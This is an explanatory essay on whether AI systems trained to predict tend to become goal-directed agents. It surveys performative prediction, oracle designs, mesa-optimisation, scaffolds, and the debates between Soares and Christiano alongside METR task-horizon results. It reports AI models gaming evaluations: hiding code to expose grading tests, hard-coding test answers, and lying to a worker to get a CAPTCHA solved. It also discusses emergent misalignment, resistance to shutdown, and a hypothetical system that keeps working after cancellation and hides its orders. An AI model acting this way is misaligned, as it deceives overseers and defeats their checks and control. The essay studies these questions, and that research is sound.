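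The objection most relevant to superintelligence is that a competitive system must actively look things up, run code, ask follow-up questions and adapt to what it finds. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can do all this while the Predictor stays free of goals. They say any learned component that chooses tools should be judged by whether the Predictor's estimates improve, not by whether something desirable happens in the world. This keeps goals out of the part that is hardest to inspect, but if the scaffold selects actions for their effect on a goal, the whole system is an agent. The safety case covers only the Predictor and leaves the design of such agents to later work. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI.

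## How a system trained to predict can come to act as an agent

LawZero set strict training rules for Scientist AI out of concern that developers may train a system only to predict and still get one that selects its outputs for their effects. If that happens easily, a superintelligent predictor might be possible to build but hard to keep from becoming an agent, which would support the tendency claim. Researchers have described several ways it could happen, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

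### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a widely trusted forecasting system announces the chance that a bank will suffer a run. If it announces less than 50%, most depositors stay calm and the true chance is 40%. If it announces 50% or more, many of them withdraw their money and the true chance is 95%. Two announcements are therefore accurate once people have heard them, 40% and 95%. When an announcement of $p$ is accurate, its expected log loss is

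$$L(p) = -\,p \ln p \;-\; (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The lowest expected log loss is 0.67 nats (0.97 bits) when the run has a 40% chance of happening and 0.20 nats (0.29 bits) when it has a 95% chance. A nearly certain event is easier to predict, so a process that selects systems for low loss after their announcements take effect will favour one that causes the run, even if nobody involved wished the bank any harm.

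People who understand this effect can still contribute to it. In an example from Levmore (2026), *Capital Markets and Oracles*, a Federal Reserve forecast of recession leads firms to build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. A factory owner who understands self-fulfilling prophecies still has reason to build less, because other owners will probably believe the forecast.

The AI researcher Abram Demski explored this problem in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a company whose machine can predict almost anything. An intern worries that if the machine says stocks will rise, they will, and that it must somehow choose among several forecasts that would each come true. A mathematician answers that the machine doesn't plan ahead. Training only moves its outputs towards what it should have said last time, and its forecasts might cycle without ever reaching a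 self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine's internal parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by causing events that the other traders didn't expect. Demski leaves the dispute open.

Part of the dispute has since become a research field called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to data and then release it, which changes the data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of "best forecast" in such a cycle. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all forecasts when each is scored on the data it produces. In the bank example, 40% and 95% are both stable, but only 95% is optimal.

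The distinction matters because different kinds of training lead to different forecasts. Suppose the developers repeatedly retrain the system to match the latest frequency of bank runs. If the first forecast is 30%, runs happen 40% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 40%, where it stays. If the first forecast is 60%, the forecast ends up at 95%. The result depends on the starting point, and this retraining won't move a forecast from 40% to 95%, even though the loss is lower at 95%.

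Optimal forecasts may not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the true probability, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. A simple case shows why. Suppose an announcement of 70% makes the true chance 70%, and each further percentage point announced adds 0.3 points to the true chance. If the system announces $x$ and the true chance becomes $y$, its expected squared error is

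$$(x-y)^2 + y(1-y), \qquad y = 0.7 + 0.3\,(x-0.7)$$

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The total is lowest when the system announces 85%, which makes the true chance 74.5%. The system then overstates the chance by 10.5 percentage points, but its expected error falls from 0.210 to 0.201 because the event has become more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a specially designed scoring rule can make the inaccuracy as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions, and proved that no rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes.

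A good track record would not reveal that a predictor is shaping the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes.

### When training rewards influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether trained systems learn to exploit their influence over what they later have to predict. In the simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction for both is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds a small error now but makes the next prediction easier, because it removes the randomness from the other number at the next step.

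Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, learned the honest answer. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The systems then often distorted their answers to make later predictions easier, even though the scoring had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made users' interests shift earlier, faster and by a larger amount.

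Gradient descent takes each outcome as given and adjusts the system to bring its output closer to that outcome. Selection between finished systems, by contrast, rewards anything that raised their scores, including their effects on the outcomes. A company that releases five versions of its bank forecaster and keeps the one with the best record is selecting in this way, perhaps without realising it. The Scientist AI design rules out this kind of selection because it can reward influence on outcomes.

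Models trained with some methods do exploit their influence, but this evidence comes from small simulations. For language models, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a direct test. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They ask again, this time saying they will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments only when told that the researchers will follow its prediction, it may be choosing a future that is easy to predict.

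### Old data and unread answers

The simplest remedy is to train only on fixed past data, which the system's answers cannot change. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gives two conditions. Only an automatic program may use the system's output during training, and that output must not influence whoever records the correct answers. Pretraining on old text largely meets both conditions. However, fixed data goes out of date as the world changes, and a forecaster that keeps learning from new data starts to learn from the effects of its own announcements.

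Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle that can keep learning. It gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. A random device occasionally seals the answer, and a program later compares it with what happened. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, and $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. $I_E$ is 1 if the device sealed the answer and 0 if people read it. A bank forecaster trained this way gains nothing by causing a run, because the run would happen only when its reward is zero anyway. Its best policy is to report the chance of a run in a world where nobody sees its forecast.

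A forecast that is accurate when nobody reads it is often wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody read, but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, it learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

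Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues more generally that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a forecast for a world where they don't read it describes the wrong world. The same objection applies to the hypothetical questions in the Scientist AI proposal. Heitzig accepts that answers influence events and tries to remove the system's choice of which answer to give. His oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule fixed in advance. The set is the smallest one that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of it and acting on that part.

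In the bank example, if the chance of a run is 40% when no forecast appears, the rule gives only 40%. If the chance without a forecast is 60%, announcing 60% pushes it to 95%, so the simplest version of the rule, which reports an interval, gives 60% to 95%. This removes the incentive to steer the outcome, but the answer is sometimes vague. Heitzig's own example is a start-up whose chance of success would become 10%, 80% or 90% if that figure were announced. A version of the rule that treats all three alike reports 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder.

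Another approach is to retrain towards a stable forecast, which Oesterheld and colleagues recommend because it rewards accuracy without rewarding the system for choosing one accurate forecast over another. The result may still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which methods for finding a stable point converge on the highest possible loss.

Sealing answers also has practical limits. Chemists who ask whether a molecule will work must sometimes make and test it without reading the forecast, or the oracle will have nothing to learn from. The design can also fail when several companies run oracles on the same question. One company may seal its forecast while depositors react to another's, so each oracle can learn from the effects of the others' forecasts.

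### A planner that nobody specified

Training on fixed past data doesn't determine how a system will behave after release. On old bank records, a system that reports what it expects gives the same answers as one that picks the announcement with the lowest prediction loss, so training scores them equally. Their answers differ only once their announcements can affect what depositors do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would ignore every effect of its own predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and no known training method makes it more likely.

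Training searches through possible settings of a model's internal numbers and keeps those that score well. The resulting model might itself carry out a search, comparing possible outputs and selecting one by some criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a model a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. Training affects the mesa-objective only through the model's outputs, so the mesa-objective may match the training score on the training data but differ from it elsewhere.

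Planning can make a predictor more accurate. A model can better predict the moves in records of strong chess games if it works out which moves are good, and a chemist's notes if it works out what someone with that chemist's aims would try next. In both cases, the model uses somebody else's plan to give more accurate probabilities. The predictor would itself become an agent only if it used planning to choose its own outputs to bring about some result beyond accurate prediction.

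Researchers have found planning inside trained networks. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model showed internal activity for the word "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. It then ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Nobody had given it a planning procedure, but it formed plans internally, and editing them changed its moves.

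Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is part of writing a poem, and the Sokoban network was solving the kind of puzzle that reinforcement learning had trained it to solve, so neither case involves a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues point to more worrying evidence, including cases where language models deceived people, changed their behaviour when they detected a test, or resisted shutdown. But developers generally train such models further after pretraining, often with rewards, so these results don't show what training on prediction alone produces.

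The main reason to doubt that prediction produces goals of this kind is that they make predictions less accurate. Suppose some part of the bank forecaster gives a slightly wrong answer today to make next month's events easier to predict. Gradient descent weakens that part because of today's error, and next month's gain does not offset this. Commenters on *Counterfactual Oracles* raise this point but also reply that a planner that optimizes for later results might be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one that optimizes only for the current answer. If optimizing for later results never worsens an answer during training, training does not remove that goal.

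Bengio and colleagues' theorem relies on the more reassuring view in this disagreement. It is known that systems trained to predict can plan internally, but a lasting goal that arises from prediction alone is still a theoretical possibility.

### Imitating the people who wrote the text

A language model can acquire goal-directed behaviour more directly, because the people who wrote its training text had goals. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer known as Janus compared a model that predicts text to the laws of physics, which govern a world that contains agents but are not an agent themselves. In the same way, the model can produce a scheming politician on one page and a patient nurse on the next without having either character's aims.

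Engineers often train an agent by having it copy records of what other agents did, a method called behavioural cloning. Gwern argues that pretraining on text is behavioural cloning on a huge scale, because nearly all text records what people said, planned and did. On this view, language models already contain a great deal of agency and produce plans even when nobody asks for them.

Much of this dispute is about whether to call the agent the model or a character it is imitating. Suppose a transcript shows a chemist planning to hide a failed trial from a regulator. An accurate predictor of the transcript will continue the deception. If a program then emails the continuation to the regulator, the regulator is deceived whether the aim belonged to the model or to the character.

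Jan Kulveit says in the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that the simulator view largely reinvents ideas from active inference, a theory that describes minds as systems that try to predict their sensory inputs. In that theory, an animal can reduce its prediction errors by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. A model that writes one reply and stops has little opportunity to make its predictions come true, but it gains one if its outputs keep changing its later inputs.

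One experiment shows how easily training on text can change the character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote insecure code without warning the user. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time, including some that proposed that AIs should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned what the examples implied about their author, as well as how to write bad code. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to behave as an assistant, but this experiment trained it only to predict text.

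Sceptics reply that language models show no drive of their own. They respond to a prompt and then stop, and a different prompt produces a different character. This fairly describes a model fresh from pretraining, but it fits commercial assistants less well. Developers train those assistants to keep the same character in every conversation, which also makes any goals that belong to the character more stable. Bengio and colleagues also worry that pretraining passes on human drives such as self-preservation.

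Trained models clearly imitate agents, though researchers still disagree about whether the imitated goals belong to the model. Imitation is a limited route to superintelligence because copied plans are only about as good as the originals, even if the model produces them much faster.

### A loop and a set of tools

People can also deliberately turn a predictor into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that carries out the actions the model predicts. For example, if a language model is given the log of a drug project, it only has to predict the next entry, perhaps "order compound 14", and the scaffold places the order.

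This version depends on the model's ability to imitate a competent chemist. Another version works even if the predictor wasn't trained on human plans. The scaffold lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate the chance that each will lead to a successful drug, and takes the action with the highest chance. This takes only a few lines of code, and it restores a crude form of the planner we removed from AIXI. The agent's quality also depends on the list of actions and on how far ahead the scaffold searches, so an excellent predictor isn't always enough to make the agent excellent.

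This route has the strongest evidence of all, because people use such systems every day. Gwern recalls that within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its models in June 2020, someone had connected one to a command line and tried to make it run on its own. Later products let models browse the web and write and run code. Developers now often train models specifically for this kind of work, so we can't infer from the success of current agents how well a pure predictor would do in the same loop.

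This supports the tendency claim if "tend" refers to what people do with predictors. It doesn't support the necessity claim, because the predictor had its abilities before anyone added the loop. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their own Predictor this way. Whether such a system wants anything in a deeper sense is a separate dispute.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

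Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI could recommend its own conversion into an agent. Suppose its users ask for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. These include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal, and the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The conversion doesn't have to be explicit. The plan might be a complicated scheme that turns the AI into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the AI constantly and always follow its recommendations.

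The drug chemists could encounter a harmless version of this. Suppose they ask for the cheapest way to find a molecule within two years, and the system advises them to connect it to the laboratory robots so it can work through the night. This may be good advice. The system could reach it just by ranking plans by how likely they are to succeed, without any preference for being an agent.

One reader of Armstrong's essay objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Many planners will never propose the kind of plan Armstrong describes, because they search only a narrow set of options, such as roads. Armstrong's argument applies only to a planner that understands what it is, can consider changes to itself, and ranks plans without giving any weight to keeping people in control.

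Another reader suggested that an instruction to do a finite task and stop would be enough, since an agent that never stops would disobey it. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. The instruction doesn't limit what the plan contains.

A third objection was that the scenario is too vague, and that future tools will probably develop from earlier ones that never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong answered that it is easy to construct a toy case in which a tool's best plan is to become an agent, and that the question is how far such cases apply to the real world. The essay includes no experiment on that question, so the argument is only theoretical so far.

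People also have to accept the plan. If the chemists can see that it gives the AI control of the laboratory, they can refuse or ask for the best plan that leaves them in charge. They have less protection against a plan too complicated for them to follow. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would help, because it also checks answers before anyone sees them, but it can catch a dangerous plan only if the Predictor correctly predicts what the plan would do.

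## Whether long tasks require a system that pursues goals

A drug project lasts months, and much of what happens is unplanned. A supplier sends the wrong compound, a promising molecule turns out to be toxic, or a robot breaks down. Perhaps only a system that pursues a goal can complete a project like this, even if a predictor can answer any single question as well as an agent. If so, the necessity claim is true of long tasks, which include much of the work people hope a superintelligence will do.

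### Returning to the target after every obstacle

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) made this case in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted that AI systems would be agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

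He uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks call for this behaviour because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. Suppose a project has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of going wrong. A system that can't recover from a mistake finishes the project 37% of the time. One that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes finishes 90% of the time. With 1,000 steps, the figures are 0.004% and 37%. To repair a mistake, a system has to compare its current state with the target and work towards the target again, which is what Soares means by wanting.

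Soares adds that the system's target may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. He also warns that a system very good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

A later review, posted beneath the essay, calls its central idea obvious but important. An investor may complain that AI can't yet found and run a company, while a safety researcher is relieved that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals by itself. They are describing the same limitation, and companies are working to remove it. The reviewer also lists ways around the problem that Soares didn't discuss. For example, a system might want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity, as people sometimes do.

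### Planning one step at a time

Instead of building a system that pursues goals, people could ask an oracle for a complete plan and carry it out themselves. Soares argued in an earlier comment that such a plan would be too big. Suppose the drug project has 20 steps and each experiment has 10 possible results. A plan that covers every case has $10^{20}$ branches, and a computer that wrote a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Surprising results also call for new ideas, so the planner would have to work out what it would learn from experiments that will never happen.

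The project follows only one branch, so chemists who return to the oracle after each result need to ask only 20 questions. Soares had considered this arrangement, but he argued that calling such a system an oracle is falsely reassuring. It receives every observation and returns the next action, and people may be unable to tell what that action is for. They would need to make the system safe, just as they would an agent.

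The tree is too large for a fixed plan, so something has to keep thinking as the results come in. That could be a system that answers each question without having a goal for how the project ends.

### A system that would serve any goal

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made this reply to Soares. Suppose the chemists ask at every step which action would give them the best chance of a successful drug. The system answers well, adapts to each setback, and the project succeeds. A rival company then asks the same system how to get its own drug to market first, and the system helps just as well. It is good at working out which actions lead to which results, but it may not prefer any of those results.

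Christiano accepted that language models already want things by Soares's definition, because a model told to achieve something will suggest ways around obstacles. He objected that warnings about AI need a stronger meaning, because they depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. In his view, the argument switches between the two meanings. Its first step is that any system that completes a long task counts as wanting to complete it, and its second is that a system with wants will undermine its overseers' tests.

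Another commenter described training that might produce a system of the kind Christiano had in mind. The system works on a six-month project, and a reviewer rates each hour of its actions by how useful they look for the final objective. One project yields about 1,000 ratings, one for each working hour, but only one final result. Training on the ratings favours actions that a reviewer will approve of, and the system may never come to care how the project ends. The commenter compared this to a corporation, which can pursue long-term aims through staff who don't share them. However, reviewers may mark down good actions that they don't understand. This could make the system much less capable, though the commenter thought the size of the loss was unclear.

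Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that Christiano had described a safe kind of wanting, which still counts as wanting. He regarded wanting as a matter of degree and thought language models do more of it when developers train them to follow instructions and put them in a scaffold. He considered it important whether people can see and change a system's goals, but preferred to keep that question out of the definition. He agreed that prospects would be good if capable systems kept reasoning in words that people could read and trust, but worried that heavy use of reinforcement learning might make their goals harder to read and control.

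Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for four different properties:

| Property | What it would look like in the drug project |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal when told to | The system finds another supplier after a failed delivery, because the chemists asked it for a drug |
| Having one goal across situations | It favours the same outcome whether the chemists ask about molecules, budgets or hiring |
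| Keeping the goal when redirected | It goes on looking for the drug after the chemists cancel the project |
| Hiding the goal | It reports that it has stopped, then orders compounds under another project's name |

Soares's argument is convincing about pursuing a goal when told to, since completing a long task is nearly the same thing. It gives less support to the other three. Soares cites chess programs as a partial case of wanting, because they reach checkmate however the opponent moves. A commenter replied that the program does nothing if someone flips the board over, because it treats the opponent's moves as obstacles but has no concept of the person who owns the board. How dangerous a system is therefore depends on what it treats as an obstacle. Long projects do support Soares's argument on this point, because budget cuts and reluctant colleagues are obstacles that a good project manager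 learns to work around.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two researchers, discusses whether a system that pursues a goal when told to would come to have one goal in every context. One researcher holds that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that goals which vary with context are unstable once a system reflects on them. For example, a system that works for the chemists on Monday and for their rival on Tuesday might foresee the switch and try to prevent it. The other researcher doubts key parts of this argument. One gap is that the system would have to care on Monday about Tuesday's results, and a system that only aims to answer the current question well has no reason to interfere. Theorems about coherent preferences are relevant to whether a system would end up with one goal, but they also rest on assumptions.

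### Planners that only display their plans

In his proposal for tool AI, Karnofsky sketched the tool as a short program that scores the predicted outcome of every possible action and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that this sketch takes four very hard steps for granted: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan to the user.

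He illustrated the search problem with the Rubik's Cube. Checking what a sequence of moves does is easy, but by his account researchers took about 30 years to show that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that outdid humans on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own software, so it would be choosing what to investigate next even if it never acted outside the computer.

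The final step, reporting the plan, creates a different difficulty. Suppose the planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People may be unable to check even how the protein will fold, so the designers need to specify what counts as a good explanation. In Yudkowsky's more exact version, the system models its user and chooses the explanation that will bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth. That system selects its output for its effect on a person, so it is an agent even though it only displays text. If the designers instead score explanations by how well things turn out, the system may score highest by telling the user something false that leads to a good result.

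Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best design, but he argued that an instruction to only make suggestions sounds safer in English than it does as mathematics. His objection applies only to planners that choose explanations based on the effects those explanations will have. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by reporting probabilities without regard to what people do with them. Commercial assistants are closer to what he described, because developers train them on people's ratings, which reinforces explanations that please the reader.

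### Why agency might be the best general method

Kokotajlo made a broader argument in an earlier series of essays. He describes an agent as a learner and a planner joined in a loop. The planner chooses actions that bring the learner more useful data and the planner more resources, so each round makes the next more effective. Knowledge, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so the loop is a good way to achieve almost anything. He concludes that developers who select systems for learning fast and scoring highly in many environments will end up with agents, and that they would have to do something clever and costly to get an equally powerful system that isn't one.

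Kokotajlo compares agents to motor vehicles. For most transport jobs, a machine that moves itself is better than a chain of conveyor belts or cranes. The vehicle doesn't use its cargo during the journey, and he thinks a powerful agent would likewise make little use of its final goal for most of the time. It could gather knowledge and resources that would serve many other goals equally well, and turn to its own goal near the end.

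He also considers systems that copy successful behaviour without planning. They can look much like agents but tend to fall behind on tasks with no good examples to copy, such as superhuman work.

Kokotajlo presents this as an empirical claim and says he has nothing like a proof. His prediction also depends on what developers select for. Like Legg and Hutter's score, it assumes environments in which a system has to act. Pretraining selects for predicting text, and the resulting models had broad knowledge but little initiative. In 2023, a commenter looking back on the exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky was surprised by this because they had expected so much general ability to require agency. Kokotajlo's argument applies more directly to later training, in which companies select models for completing tasks.

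### How long a task AI can finish

Soares tied wanting to the ability to complete long tasks, and researchers can now measure that ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the length of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures. A curve of this kind can be written as

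$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

The horizon grew quickly during 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that she had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports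 that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate.

The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

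Equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even with these corrections, AI has improved enormously at the long tasks that Soares called a weakness in 2023.

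METR's main measure consists of software tasks, and the models do worse on tasks where success is harder to define. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on work that depends on judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none performed as well as Epoch would expect of an employee. Soares could argue that wanting matters most for these tasks, because the worker has to keep pursuing an aim when nobody has defined success.

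But the way METR runs its tests supports Christiano. It gives the same model a different goal in each task, and the model pursues whichever goal it gets. A system can therefore complete a week of software work by pursuing the goal it is given, without having the same goal in every situation.

### What the models pursue

A model may be able to achieve a goal without trying very hard. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how much of its ability a language model uses towards the goal in its instructions. They tested models on the separate skills that a task required, worked out how well each model could do by using those skills fully, and compared this with how well it did on the whole task. The measure is roughly

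$$G = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{achievable result} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to pick the best of ten molecules from noisy measurements. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Given how well the model measures and averages, it could succeed 80% of the time by taking every useful measurement, but it stops early and succeeds 59% of the time. Its score is 0.7 because it achieves 49 of the 70 percentage points it could have gained over guessing. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its limited abilities.

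Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompting it to try harder made only a moderate difference. These models could therefore do useful work without using their full ability. The models of 2026 complete much longer tasks, so we can't infer from the 2025 scores how goal-directed the newer models are.

Language model agents can also drift from their goals during a task. In another 2025 experiment, researchers gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but every model drifted to some extent. As their context grew longer, the models became more likely to repeat patterns in it, which correlated with more drift. Such drift is nearly the opposite of how Soares's stubborn system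 behaves, since that system returns to its target every time.

Researchers still don't agree on how to identify a system's goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) compares two approaches. One attributes a goal to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour, and the other requires finding a state inside the model that corresponds to the goal. The paper finds problems with both, including the difficulty of distinguishing a system that has a goal from one that is merely able to achieve it, and argues that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer.

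There is little evidence that the agents of 2026 carry goals from one task to the next. The most suggestive comes from a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

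The cheating fits a prediction in Christiano's reply to Soares. He thought a system that gets high reward in many contexts is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that usually goes with it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence, whether or not the tasks were long. A model that seeks a high score by any available means on every task would have one goal across situations. But training may instead have taught GPT-5.6 Sol a collection of tricks that often work. METR also believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat, which suggests the behaviour is at least partly a response to the situation.

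Some older models hid what they were doing. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, collects several cases and argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Users reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expected answers directly into programs to pass tests, and sometimes hid this code in other files. GPT-4 got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Both models were working on tasks that people had assigned. The cases show deception in pursuit of a goal, but not a private goal that lasts after the task ends.

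### Whose expectations fared better

In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that would beat a random novel from a typical American bookstore at least half the time, as judged by blinded readers or a suitably reliable AI. If that happened, the commenter was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which makes the chance of both about 60%. The commenter expected most of the agency to come from the scaffold, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise and carry out its work in a loop, rather than from the model itself. Christiano had separately questioned Soares's example of books with foreshadowing, since a system can decide what will happen, note it down, and then write the story with hints of it.

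The date has passed without a clear result because nobody appears to have published the comparison that the prediction called for. *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?* (2025) describes a novelist's attempt to have AI write a book of about 50,000 words and answers the title's question with "a meandering yes", but the attempt was not a blind contest against published novels. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* concludes that AI can outdo professionals at very short stories, at least for undemanding readers, mainly because the professionals' stories were poor. It adds that writing such stories takes very different skills from writing novels. Even with the right comparison, the part of the prediction about tool-like systems would be hard to judge, because the participants never agreed on what "tool-like" meant.

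Soares was right that AI's abilities to complete long tasks and to work around obstacles would improve together, though his definition of wanting nearly guarantees this. The cheating also supports his warning that a capable system may treat its users' restrictions as obstacles. In 2023, a defender of his institute's view promised to admit a serious mistake if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people. Three years later, the best systems can already take such series of actions on their own. The expectation that most agency would come from the scaffold now looks doubtful, because companies train the models themselves to act as agents.

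Christiano's expectations about whether long tasks require lasting goals have been more accurate than Soares's. Systems that take a new goal from each prompt now complete a week's worth of software work. Soares wrote that success at long tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction or at least an extreme surprise. That is true if "wanting" has his behaviourist sense, but the evidence so far doesn't support it if wanting means having goals that last across situations or survive redirection. Models can't yet reliably do tasks that take months and depend on judgement, so evidence from those tasks could still change this conclusion.

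## What theorems say about competence, preferences and world models

Soares and Christiano disagreed about whether a system that pursues whatever goal people give it would also develop one goal of its own. Some safety researchers have approached this kind of question mathematically. They argue that a very capable system won't waste things it values, and that any system that avoids such waste must act as if it maximised expected utility. This means acting as if it had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility. If the researchers are right, every superintelligence will behave like an agent with one consistent goal, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

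### Money pumps and expected utility

Suppose the system running the drug project must choose among licences for three molecules. It prefers A to B because A binds better, B to C because B is less toxic, and C to A because C is cheaper to make. It starts with the licence for B. It accepts a dealer's offer of A in exchange for B and a dollar. It then pays a dollar to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B. It has B again and is three dollars poorer, although it preferred what it got at every swap.

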